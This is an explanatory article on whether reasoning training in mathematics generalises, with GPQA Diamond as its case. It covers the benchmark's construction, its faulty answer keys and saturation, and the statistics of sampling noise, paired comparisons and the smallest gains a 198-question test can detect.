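# Measuring whether reasoning training generalises: GPQA Diamond, repeated sampling and the reading of small score differences

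## Background: reasoning training and the tests of its reach

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary model may answer a hard question immediately, but a reasoning model first writes hundreds or thousands of tokens in which it sets up the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. Developers train models to do this mostly on mathematics and computer code. Many then report that the model has improved in other subjects too, usually citing a gain of a few percentage points on a test such as GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

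### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL for short), the model learns from its own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in detail. The model samples 16 answers to each training question, and a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm then rates each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a rating of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the positively rated answers more probable and those of the others less so. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the ratings are zero and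 the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way, without any worked solutions, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its answers grew longer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate complete worked solutions to questions by raising the probability it gives to each successive token of the solution. The solutions often come from a stronger model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had a 32-billion-parameter model answer mathematics questions, discarded every response with a wrong final answer, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the rest. According to the theoretical analysis by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training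 questions, whereas SFT strengthens only the strategies demonstrated in the worked solutions. Many reasoning models are trained with both methods. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through a small round of SFT, then RL, then SFT on about 805,000 examples, then RL again.

Of those 805,000 examples, 395,000 were mathematics and 211,000 were code, together three quarters of the total. They make up so much of the data mainly because a computer can mark the answers. Huan and colleagues point out that mathematics problems are well posed and often have a single number as the solution. A program either passes its test cases or fails them. DeepSeek left proofs out of its RL data because their correctness is hard to determine. Even for problems with a definite answer, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer matching simple but brittle, since a model may solve a problem correctly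 but write the answer in a form that the marking program does not recognise.

Training data is harder to build for subjects other than mathematics and code. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built an RL data set covering six domains. For science, they needed a second language model to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference. They kept only 3,600 of the original 232,000 science questions after removing duplicates, unsuitable items and questions of the wrong difficulty. Mathematics and code still made up 79% of the finished data set.

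### Three claims under one name

A higher score after training can support three claims: that the model has improved on unseen questions of the kind it trained on, on a harder or newer test of that kind, or in a subject that the training left out. Papers call all three "generalisation", although evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) trained small models by RL on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection. They tested the models on the 500 MATH problems they had set aside, on recent AIME contests, and on two tests they call out-of-domain: GPQA Diamond and a 500-question sample of MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from physics to law. The scores below are percentages for a 4-billion-parameter model. The "best rival" is the highest score among four other RL methods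 that used the same training problems.

| Test | Relation to the training data | Before training | Best rival | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | same kind, unseen questions | 39.9 | 75.5 | 76.4 |
| AIME 2026 | same kind, harder and newer | 1.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | other subjects | 24.2 | 38.4 | 39.6 |
| MMLU-Pro sample | mostly other subjects | 34.8 | 57.3 | 57.7 |

Training raised every score. The new method beat its four rivals on the left-over MATH problems and GPQA Diamond, but all four beat it on AIME 2026. MMLU-Pro also contains mathematics questions, so a gain there after mathematics training is only partly a gain in other subjects.

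Other papers use these terms more loosely. *GRAIL* (2026) reports on the generalisation of models trained on a large mathematics collection, but all six of its tests are also in mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), "out-of-domain transfer" means transfer from finding counterexamples to standard mathematical reasoning benchmarks. These tasks do differ, but transfer between them is little evidence of transfer to a subject such as chemistry.

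A held-out test can still be in-domain. A test is held-out if its questions were not among the training questions, but it is out-of-domain only if the training data did not cover its subject or type of task. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, but its RL data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 93% of them in physics, biology and chemistry, the three subjects GPQA Diamond covers. The score is good evidence that the model can answer questions of that sort, but no evidence that skill in mathematics carried over to them.

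Reasoning training starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text from web pages and books, including text about physics and chemistry. When the reasoning training covers only mathematics, other subjects are therefore "out-of-domain" only with respect to that training, and any improvement on them may come from better use of knowledge the base model already had.

### The usual protocol

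A typical test of transfer runs as follows.

1. Train a base model on mathematics.
2. Put each question of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro or a coding test to the trained model, usually several times.
3. Extract the final choice from each answer, normally with a program that looks for a letter in the place where the prompt asked for it. For a coding test, run the submitted program on test cases.
4. Mark each answer right or wrong and average the marks.
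5. Do the same for a baseline.
6. Report the difference, and if it is positive, call it generalisation.

Yu and colleagues followed this pattern with eight answers per question. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) also broadly followed it in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*. They trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems and reported that their method transfers to GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro without any data from those domains.

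The baseline in step 5 may be the model before training or the same model trained by a rival method, and the choice changes both the size and the meaning of the gain. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Yu's method scored 28.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 21.1% for the untrained model and 26.1% for the best rival. The gain is 7.4 points when testing whether mathematics training helps at all, and 2.4 points when testing whether this recipe helps more than another. Each GPQA Diamond question is worth about half a point, so 2.4 points amount to fewer than five questions.

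A fair comparison also holds the rest of the procedure fixed. Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared only models trained from the same family of base models, and ran them all with the same evaluation code and sampling settings. Otherwise, a difference in score may come from the prompt, the extraction program or the sampling rather than the training.

### Sampling and the score

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because its tokens are sampled. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability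 of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a single different draw near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final letter.

Each question therefore has its own probability of success, which depends on the temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this by typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. At temperature zero, with outside sources of randomness removed, a model either always solves a given question or never does. As the temperature rises, the probability falls from 1 for some questions, while for others it climbs from 0 to a peak and then falls. A score therefore applies to a model at a given temperature, and papers use different temperatures.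 Yu and colleagues sampled at 1.0 and DeepSeek at 0.6. DeepSeek rejected temperature zero because it led to repetitive output and large variation between successive saved versions of the same model.

A random seed is the number that starts the software's stream of random draws. Reusing a seed on identical hardware and software reproduces the same draws, whereas changing it may change the model's answers. Training also uses seeds, which determine details such as the order of the questions and the answers the model samples, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce slightly different models. To account for this, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* trains with four seeds and reports the mean and the spread.

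Researchers want to know pass@1, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions of the test. They cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it with avg@k, the share of correct answers when the model answers each question k times. An invented test of four questions, with four sampled answers to each, illustrates the arithmetic.

| Question | Correct option | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Share correct |
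|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B | 100% |
| 2 | D | D | A | D | D | 75% |
| 3 | A | C | C | A | B | 25% |
| 4 | C | A | A | A | D | 0% |
| Score of the column | | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | **50%** |

Eight of the 16 answers are correct, so avg@4 is 8/16, or 50%. The mean of the four shares in the last column gives the same figure. A researcher who had sampled only one answer per question would have reported 50%, 25% or 75%, depending on which column came up. (A different measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of its k answers is correct; here it would be 75%.)

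Yu and colleagues show that the expected value of avg@k equals the probability that a single answer is correct, whatever the value of k. A larger k makes the estimate steadier. Papers do not use consistent names for this measure. *DeepSeek-R1* reports its results as pass@1 but computes avg@k, with 64 answers for each GPQA question, or 12,672 answers for one score.

### Is the gain real, and is it reasoning?

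The first of two questions about any reported gain is whether it is real, meaning that it would appear again if the researchers sampled new answers, wrote other questions of the same kind, or repeated the training with a new seed. Gains of the usual size leave this in doubt. *Light-R1* (2025) found that runs of the same model differed by more than 3 points with 16 or fewer sampled answers per question, and by about 1 point with 64. The last three development stages of DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.7%, 71.2% and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, where the difference between the first two scores equals one question.

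The other question is whether a real score difference shows that reasoning has transferred. Transfer can't be assumed. When Cheng and colleagues trained two base models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, one model improved on many tests outside mathematics where the other got worse. A score can also rise without transfer, since the model may have seen the test or learned to finish its answer and state a choice. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases and that tests published before 2024, including GPQA, may have leaked. RL also encourages models to finish with a clear choice, because an answer that the grading program cannot read receives no reward, and DeepSeek gives an additional reward for correct layout.

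In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 21.1% on a test with four options. Picking letters at random yields 25%, and the model most likely fell below that because some of its answers contained no readable choice. Standard RL on mathematics raised its score to 25.3%. The model could have gained these 4.2 points on graduate-level science by learning only to name a letter every time.

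## GPQA Diamond as a measuring instrument

Whether a gain on GPQA Diamond counts as better reasoning depends on what the questions require. David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. "Google-proof" means that a capable person with a search engine and plenty of time should still fail. The team paid people who held or were pursuing doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry to write four-option questions in their own fields. Every question then went through the same checks.

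1. An expert in the same field answered the question and commented on it.
2. The writer revised the question once.
3. Another expert in the field answered the revised version.
4. Three non-experts, trained to doctoral level in other sciences, tried it with unrestricted web access. They spent more than half an hour per question on average and could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists the three nested sets that resulted: an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and the Diamond set of 198. A question reached Diamond if both experts answered it correctly and no more than one of the three non-experts did. Rein's team also included questions that one expert got wrong, if that expert had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. The project cost about $120,000, or about $600 per Diamond question, which helps explain why the set is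 so small.

### Human scores

The two best-known human scores, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, are for the full set of 546 questions, but leaderboards often attach them to Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, does so in the first line of its results page, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The non-expert figure can't be right for Diamond. If at most one of three non-experts answered each Diamond question correctly, their average can't exceed 33.3%.

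| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert validators | full set (546) | 65% |
| Non-experts with web access | full set (546) | 34% |
| Expert validators | Diamond (198) | 81.3% |
| Experts recruited later by OpenAI | Diamond (198) | just under 70% |
| Random guessing | either | 25% |

The 81.3% comes from *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of nine models. It is below 100% because the rule that both experts must answer correctly has an exception for demonstrable mistakes. If the figure averages over both validators, one expert was wrong on roughly 74 of Diamond's 198 questions. The figure is also too high as a human baseline, because the same experts' answers decided which questions stayed in.

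OpenAI avoided this problem by recruiting new experts with PhDs, which makes their result the fairest of the human scores on Diamond. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

### What goes into a score

A sample question on *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from another testing company, Vals AI, concerns two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The task is to choose the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart: 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. A physicist would recall that a short-lived state has a blurred energy, with a width of about ħ divided by the lifetime. Since ħ is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds, the widths are about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ electronvolts, and only 10⁻⁴ is large enough. But someone who remembers only that short lifetimes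 blur energies could skip the arithmetic, pick the largest option and get the same mark.

Other questions need hardly any calculation. Vals AI also uses a prompt that opens with five worked examples. One gives the frequency of a recessive disease and asks for the share of carriers, which takes one remembered formula and a few lines of algebra. Another asks which of four mitochondrial proteins a father is least likely to pass on, which requires knowing which one has its gene in the mitochondrion's own DNA. A third requires knowing chemists' slang for a failed separation. Vals AI describes GPQA as requiring "deep understanding and reasoning rather than fact recall", which fits the carrier question much better than the other two.

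Guessing also raises the score. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score in per cent is 25 + 75k. A score of 40% therefore corresponds to answering a fifth of the questions without guessing.

A model that can't solve a question can still improve its odds by eliminating wrong options. Ruling out one raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%, and ruling out two raises it to 50%. If a model learns to rule out one wrong option on 60 questions where it previously guessed, it will gain five correct answers on average without being able to solve any of the 60. Those five answers add 2.5 points to its score, about the size of many published gains.

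Elimination can be good reasoning. One of the expert validators praised a quantum-computing question because a solver could find the answer by checking which options satisfied two mathematical conditions, without working through the full calculation. But a solver can also eliminate an option just because one number looks wrong, and the score is the same either way.

Finally, answers that the grader can't parse count as wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the answer appears as "Answer:" followed by a letter. Bad formatting may also explain why the model Laguna M.1 scored 27.0% in Vals AI's results while Laguna XS.2 scored 55.1%, even though M.1 generated more tokens per question (about 17,700). Prompt wording and the order of the options also affect scores.

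### Knowledge or reasoning?

Method papers often present Diamond as a reasoning test. *TreeAdv* (2026), which proposes a variant of RL, calls it "a proxy for high-level scientific reasoning". The blog From the New World argues that this is plainly false, and that the way Rein's team built the test proves it. The non-experts were clever, motivated and well trained in another science. They had the web and as much time as they wanted, but scored only 34% on the full set. They lacked expertise in a narrow field, so the blog concludes that the test measures this expertise.

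This is a good argument that knowledge is necessary, but not that it is enough. The expert validators had the relevant training and still disagreed with the answer key on 35% of the full set. In a quarter of those cases, they described their own mistakes. Unlike a physicist facing an organic chemistry question, a language model has read a great deal of organic chemistry, and may fail because it can't combine what it has read.

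A direct way to check is to hold a model's knowledge fixed and vary how much it reasons. Vals AI's table lists several models twice, once with reasoning mode off and once with it on.

| Model | Score, off | Score, on | Difference | Tokens per question, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.4 | 75.0 | +5.6 | 1,870 → 8,770 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4 | 75.3 | +7.8 | 1,760 → 13,570 |
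| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5 | 85.9 | +6.3 | 1,960 → 10,490 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3 | 80.3 | +4.0 | 2,490 → 9,400 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1 | 85.4 | +23.2 | 2,880 → 6,770 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6 | 76.5 | −5.1 | 6,370 → 6,290 |

Five of the six scored higher when they wrote more before answering. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote about 6,300 tokens in both modes, so its two rows can't show whether more reasoning helps. Where both modes run on the same trained network, the gain can't come from new knowledge. Reasoning therefore improves Diamond scores, but only in a model that already knows the science it needs. The blog is right that a high score isn't evidence of general reasoning ability.

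### How far is it from mathematics?

Balachandran and colleagues count 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions in Diamond. These subjects differ in how close they are to mathematics. Many physics questions mainly require choosing an equation and solving it, and a model trained on competition mathematics has practised solving equations. Organic chemistry questions more often depend on knowing how particular molecules react.

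*Theoria* (2026) gives a rough measure of this difference. Its system certifies an answer only if it can rewrite the reasoning as explicit steps that a judge can check. On a sample of 65 Diamond questions, the system certified all 7 answers in general physics and 5 of 7 in particle physics, but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. It declined to certify 26 correct answers. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that the physics solutions look much more like mathematical derivations than the chemistry solutions do.

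OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, breaks down the scores by subject. The last column below shows each gain weighted by the number of questions.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain | Share of the total gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5 | 92.8 | 33.3 | 14.5 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2 | 64.7 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
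| Biology | 19 | 61.6 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| All | 198 | 50.6 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The gain was largest in physics, the subject nearest to mathematics. Balachandran and colleagues likewise found that all the reasoning models they tested did worse in chemistry and biology, even though the models used more tokens there. These figures can't show that mathematics training carried over, because OpenAI did not say which subjects o1's training covered. The biology row is also weak evidence that reasoning training fails in biology, because a gain of 7.6 points on 19 questions is about one and a half questions.

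For a model trained only on mathematics, Diamond is therefore a test of fairly near transfer. The base model already knows some science, and the physics calculations use skills the training exercised directly. A 5-point improvement on the physics questions alone would add 2.2 points to the total. A paper that reported only the total could present this as better reasoning across graduate-level science, even though the chemistry and biology scores had not changed.

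### Mistaken questions and the ceiling

Some of the questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. Rein has said so openly and has argued that the test remains useful all the same. His estimate starts from the full set, where experts agreed with the key 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might be faulty. In a quarter of the disagreements, though, the validator had described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to about 74% and leaves up to 26% of the full set in doubt. (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gets this backwards, saying that the 74% leaves out questions that the experts found to be flawed.)

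The Diamond filter removed most of the doubtful questions, but an expert can still agree with a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the question's writer. Rein estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. He guessed that the true share is near the top of that range, but said he had no measurement to support this.

According to Rein, such errors lower the test's usable ceiling but don't make scores below it less informative. If 5% of the questions are faulty, a perfect scientist would score about 95%. Below that level, a higher score still means more science questions answered correctly, as long as models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the wrong answers in the key.

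Above the ceiling, a model can improve only by predicting the question writer's mistakes. It can often do this because they tend to be common misconceptions or obvious slips. For example, one Diamond question on quantum computing describes a quantum state as having a property that only a quantum operation can have, but experts could still see which answer the writer wanted.

The weak point is the assumption about order, because a model that saw the answer key during training can match the wrong answers in it as easily as the right ones. Its score then means little, whether high or low.

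Two later attempts to count the errors give very different results. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026) puts the share of defective Diamond questions at 26% or more. A single independent researcher produced the estimate, relying heavily on language models as judges, supplemented by Python calculations and manual review. The paper's summary gives the minimum as 26% in one place and 26.8% in another.

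The estimate also fits poorly with current scores. If 26% of the questions had keys that nobody could work out, a model that guessed on those and answered the rest correctly would score 80.5% on average. To reach 96%, it would have to match about 85% of the defective keys. Perhaps most of the defects leave the intended answer recognisable, or models have memorised the keys, or the estimate is too high.

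Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for errors in benchmark answer keys. For each question, they fitted two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the key. One curve rises to certainty for the strongest models, since stronger models should match the key more often on a sound question, and the other falls to zero. Where the falling curve fits better, the strongest models tend to prefer another answer, so the key may be wrong.

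This method flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions they analysed. Their filters had already removed the rest of Diamond, where all the models gave the same answer or no answer was a clear favourite. They also listed the questions from their seven benchmarks that every model got wrong, and none came from Diamond.

This is the better evidence, because it rests on a stated statistical test and many different models. Across all the benchmarks combined, 81% of the flagged questions were wrong or had no single best answer. But Land and Bikel did not judge the six Diamond keys, since that takes expertise in the subject. A flagged question may be too hard for every model, and the method will miss a wrong key if strong models give the same wrong answer. If all six keys are wrong, that is 3% of Diamond, which would put the ceiling at about 97%.

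### Frontier scores

The best models have now nearly reached that ceiling. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. Artificial Analysis now lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a database that collects scores from other sources, ranks Gemini 4 Argon first with 96.4%, from an October 2026 run by Epoch AI.

GPT-6 Astra's one-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash amounts to two questions. At another reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%, less than half a question lower. Vals AI measured Gemini 3.8 Flash at 94.4%, so the change of tester (and perhaps of settings) shifted that model's score by almost as much as the gap between the two models.

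A score of 96.3% means about seven answers were marked wrong, and Land and Bikel flagged six questions as likely to have bad answer keys. Nobody has shown that they are the same questions, but the remaining room for improvement is about as large as the likely number of bad keys.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can greatly change how models rank. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describe such a case in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, about 5% of which are invalid. Among the models compared, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on the original test and the second-highest after corrections.

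Vals AI has stopped running Diamond on new models because it says performance has saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the ceiling for the test to distinguish them. Its final table, dated 1 September 2026, has 26 entries above 90%. The top two differ by half a question, which is possible because Vals AI asks each question in two prompt formats. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives GPQA as its main example of a test that lasted remarkably well but is now "clearly saturated".

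### Why small models still take it

Saturation at the top does not affect a model that scores 45%. Researchers who develop training methods usually work with models of a few billion parameters, which are cheap enough to train many times. These models often score between 25% and 60% on Diamond. Vals AI's table also has 27 entries below 60%, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In this range, faulty questions have little effect on a comparison. If models can only match the answer key by chance on six of the 198 questions, a true gain of 5 points on the others appears as a gain of about 4.8 overall.

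The test is also convenient because a program can mark the answers, a full pass takes only 198 questions, and hundreds of earlier scores are available for comparison. Balachandran and colleagues say they included it so that their results could be compared with other studies, but warn that Diamond and the AIME mathematics contest together are not enough to study reasoning. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which describes a test for compressed language models, specifies five attempts at each of the 198 questions. *USA* still used Diamond in September 2026.

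For the smallest models, however, scores near the guessing level cause much the same problem as scores near the ceiling do for the largest. If Yu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, its score of 28.5% implies that it answered about nine of the 198 questions without guessing, and the best rival's 26.1% implies about three.

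## What statistical theory says about 198 questions

A model that scores 50% on GPQA Diamond has answered 99 of the 198 questions correctly. If it answered them again, or if the experts had written 198 other questions of the same kind, the count would probably be a little different. Statistical theory gives the typical size of that difference, and from it the smallest gain that a test of this length can reliably detect.

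### The standard error of a score

Suppose the model answers each question once and gets a mark of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that it correctly answers a randomly chosen question of the kind the test represents. Each mark then has mean p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the squared mark also has mean p. The variance of a mark is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so it equals p − p², or p(1 − p).

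The variances of independent marks add up, so the sum of n marks has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get the average score divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For n = 198 this gives the following values.

| True accuracy | Standard error, in points | The same, in questions | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
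| 25% | 3.1 | 6.1 | ±6.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 7.0 | ±7.0 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 6.4 | ±6.4 |
| 96% | 1.4 | 2.8 | ±2.7 |

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. A single pass that yields 50% is compatible with a true accuracy between 43% and 57%. Halving the interval would take four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of questions.

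The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but so do the gaps between models. The one-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is smaller than the standard error of a 96% score.

### Data noise and prediction noise

This standard error combines two sources of chance, and repeated sampling reduces only one of them. Data noise arises because the test holds these questions and not others equally suitable. Prediction noise arises because the same model answers the same question differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two with a standard result, the law of total variance. If x is a question's own probability of success, then

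variance of a mark = variance of x across questions + average of x(1 − x)

The first term on the right is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. For right-or-wrong marks, they always sum to p(1 − p).

The invented four-question test in the background section illustrates the split between data variance and prediction variance. The model answered the questions correctly 100%, 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. If those shares were the true probabilities, the data variance would be their average squared distance from their mean, 0.5, which is (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.25)/4 = 0.156. The prediction variance would be (0 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0)/4 = 0.094. The two add up to 0.25, which is p(1 − p) for p = 0.5.

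Averaging k answers per question divides the prediction variance by k and leaves the data variance alone:

SE of avg@k = √((data variance + prediction variance/k)/n)

If the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. On 198 questions, the standard error then falls from 3.6 points with one answer per question to 2.5 with four, 2.2 with 16 and 2.1 with 64. It can't fall below 2.05 however many answers are sampled, so almost all of the possible reduction comes from the first 16.

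The 64 answers to each question share that question's difficulty, so they are not independent observations. Treating them as independent, with n = 12,672 in the simple formula, gives a standard error of 0.44 points at 50% accuracy, which is nearly five times too small as a measure of the total noise in this example.

When the two variances are estimated from only a few answers per question, the observed shares scatter more widely than the true probabilities, so some of the prediction noise is counted as data noise (Wang 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). The correction divides the average of share × (1 − share) by k − 1, subtracts the result from the data variance and adds it to the prediction variance. In the four-question example, the amount is 0.094/3 = 0.031, and the corrected variances are both 0.125. Without this correction, Wang's estimate of the data variance of a model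 comparison was off by about 70% on a 500-question mathematics test with five answers per question, even with thousands of questions.

Another common shortcut is to run the whole test five times and report the spread of the five totals. This spread measures only the prediction noise, and it is a poor estimate of it. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers each, Wang found that this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one built from the individual questions.

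Lowering the temperature is no substitute for averaging, and Miller advises against using it to reduce variance. At temperature zero every success probability is 0 or 1, so the prediction variance disappears, but all of p(1 − p) becomes data variance, which repeated sampling cannot reduce. Wang observed this trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed the same.

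For models that answer without reasoning first, Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct letter. This removes the prediction noise entirely. It does not work for reasoning models, because the probability they assign to each letter depends on the chain of steps they have just sampled.

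### Comparing two models on the same questions

A claim about training concerns the difference between two scores. If two models took separate tests, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two variances. When they answer the same questions, their marks tend to rise and fall together, and the formula gains another term:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models find the same questions hard. Subtracting it removes the part of the variation that both models share.

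Suppose two models answer each Diamond question once, with these invented results.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 84 | 15 | 99 |
| A wrong | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| Total | 109 | 89 | 198 |

Model B scores 55.1% and model A 50.0%, a gap of 5.1 points. The standard error of the gap, calculated from the two averages alone, is √(3.55² + 3.54²) = 5.0 points, so the gap is about one standard error. The paired calculation uses the difference on each question, which is +1 on 25 questions, −1 on 15 and 0 on the other 158. The variance of those differences is 40/198 − (10/198)² = 0.199, and the standard error is √(0.199/198), or 3.2 points. The gap is now 1.6 standard errors, which is better evidence but still below the usual threshold of 1.96.

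The same two averages could come with much stronger or weaker evidence of a difference between the models. If B had solved everything A solved plus ten more questions, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and the gap would be more than three times that. If the models' successes were unrelated, pairing the results by question would not reduce the standard error. Readers cannot tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the two averages.

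In the table above, the correlation between the two models' marks is 0.6. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests. For two models of similar accuracy, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − correlation), so those values reduce it by between 16% and 45%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired analysis typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula subtracts the covariance.)

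### The smallest gain the test can detect

At the conventional 5% level, a test declares a difference significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, since chance is as likely to pull the measured value below the threshold as to push it above. To pass in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in all. This is the minimum detectable effect, which Miller writes as

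δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ²_A/k + σ²_B/k)/n)

Here ω², the data variance of the comparison, is the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' true success probabilities. The other two terms are the models' prediction variances, each divided by the number of answers.

Miller works an example with n = 198, both prediction variances equal to 1/6 and ω² equal to 1/9, and reports that raising k from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But Miller also assumes that the success probabilities have a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5 between models, which gives ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, not 1/9. A value of 1/9 would need a correlation of one third. With ω² = 1/12, the minimum detectable effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The preprint's record lists only the original version of 1 November 2024, with no correction.

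The slip hardly affects Miller's argument, but the example is often too pessimistic for papers about training methods. These papers usually compare a model with its own earlier version, or with another model trained from the same starting point, and the two may have nearly the same chance of success on most questions. The last column below assumes that the gap between their success probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions (ω² = 0.01). With the same spread of difficulty as before, the two models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.94.

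| Answers per question | Detectable gain, Miller's assumptions with ω² = 1/12 | Detectable gain, closely related models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| no limit | 5.7 | 2.0 |

With one answer per question, the similarity of the models makes little difference because prediction noise dominates. With 64 answers per question, similarity matters a great deal. A true gap would have to be about 12 questions to be detected between two loosely related models, and five between two closely related ones.

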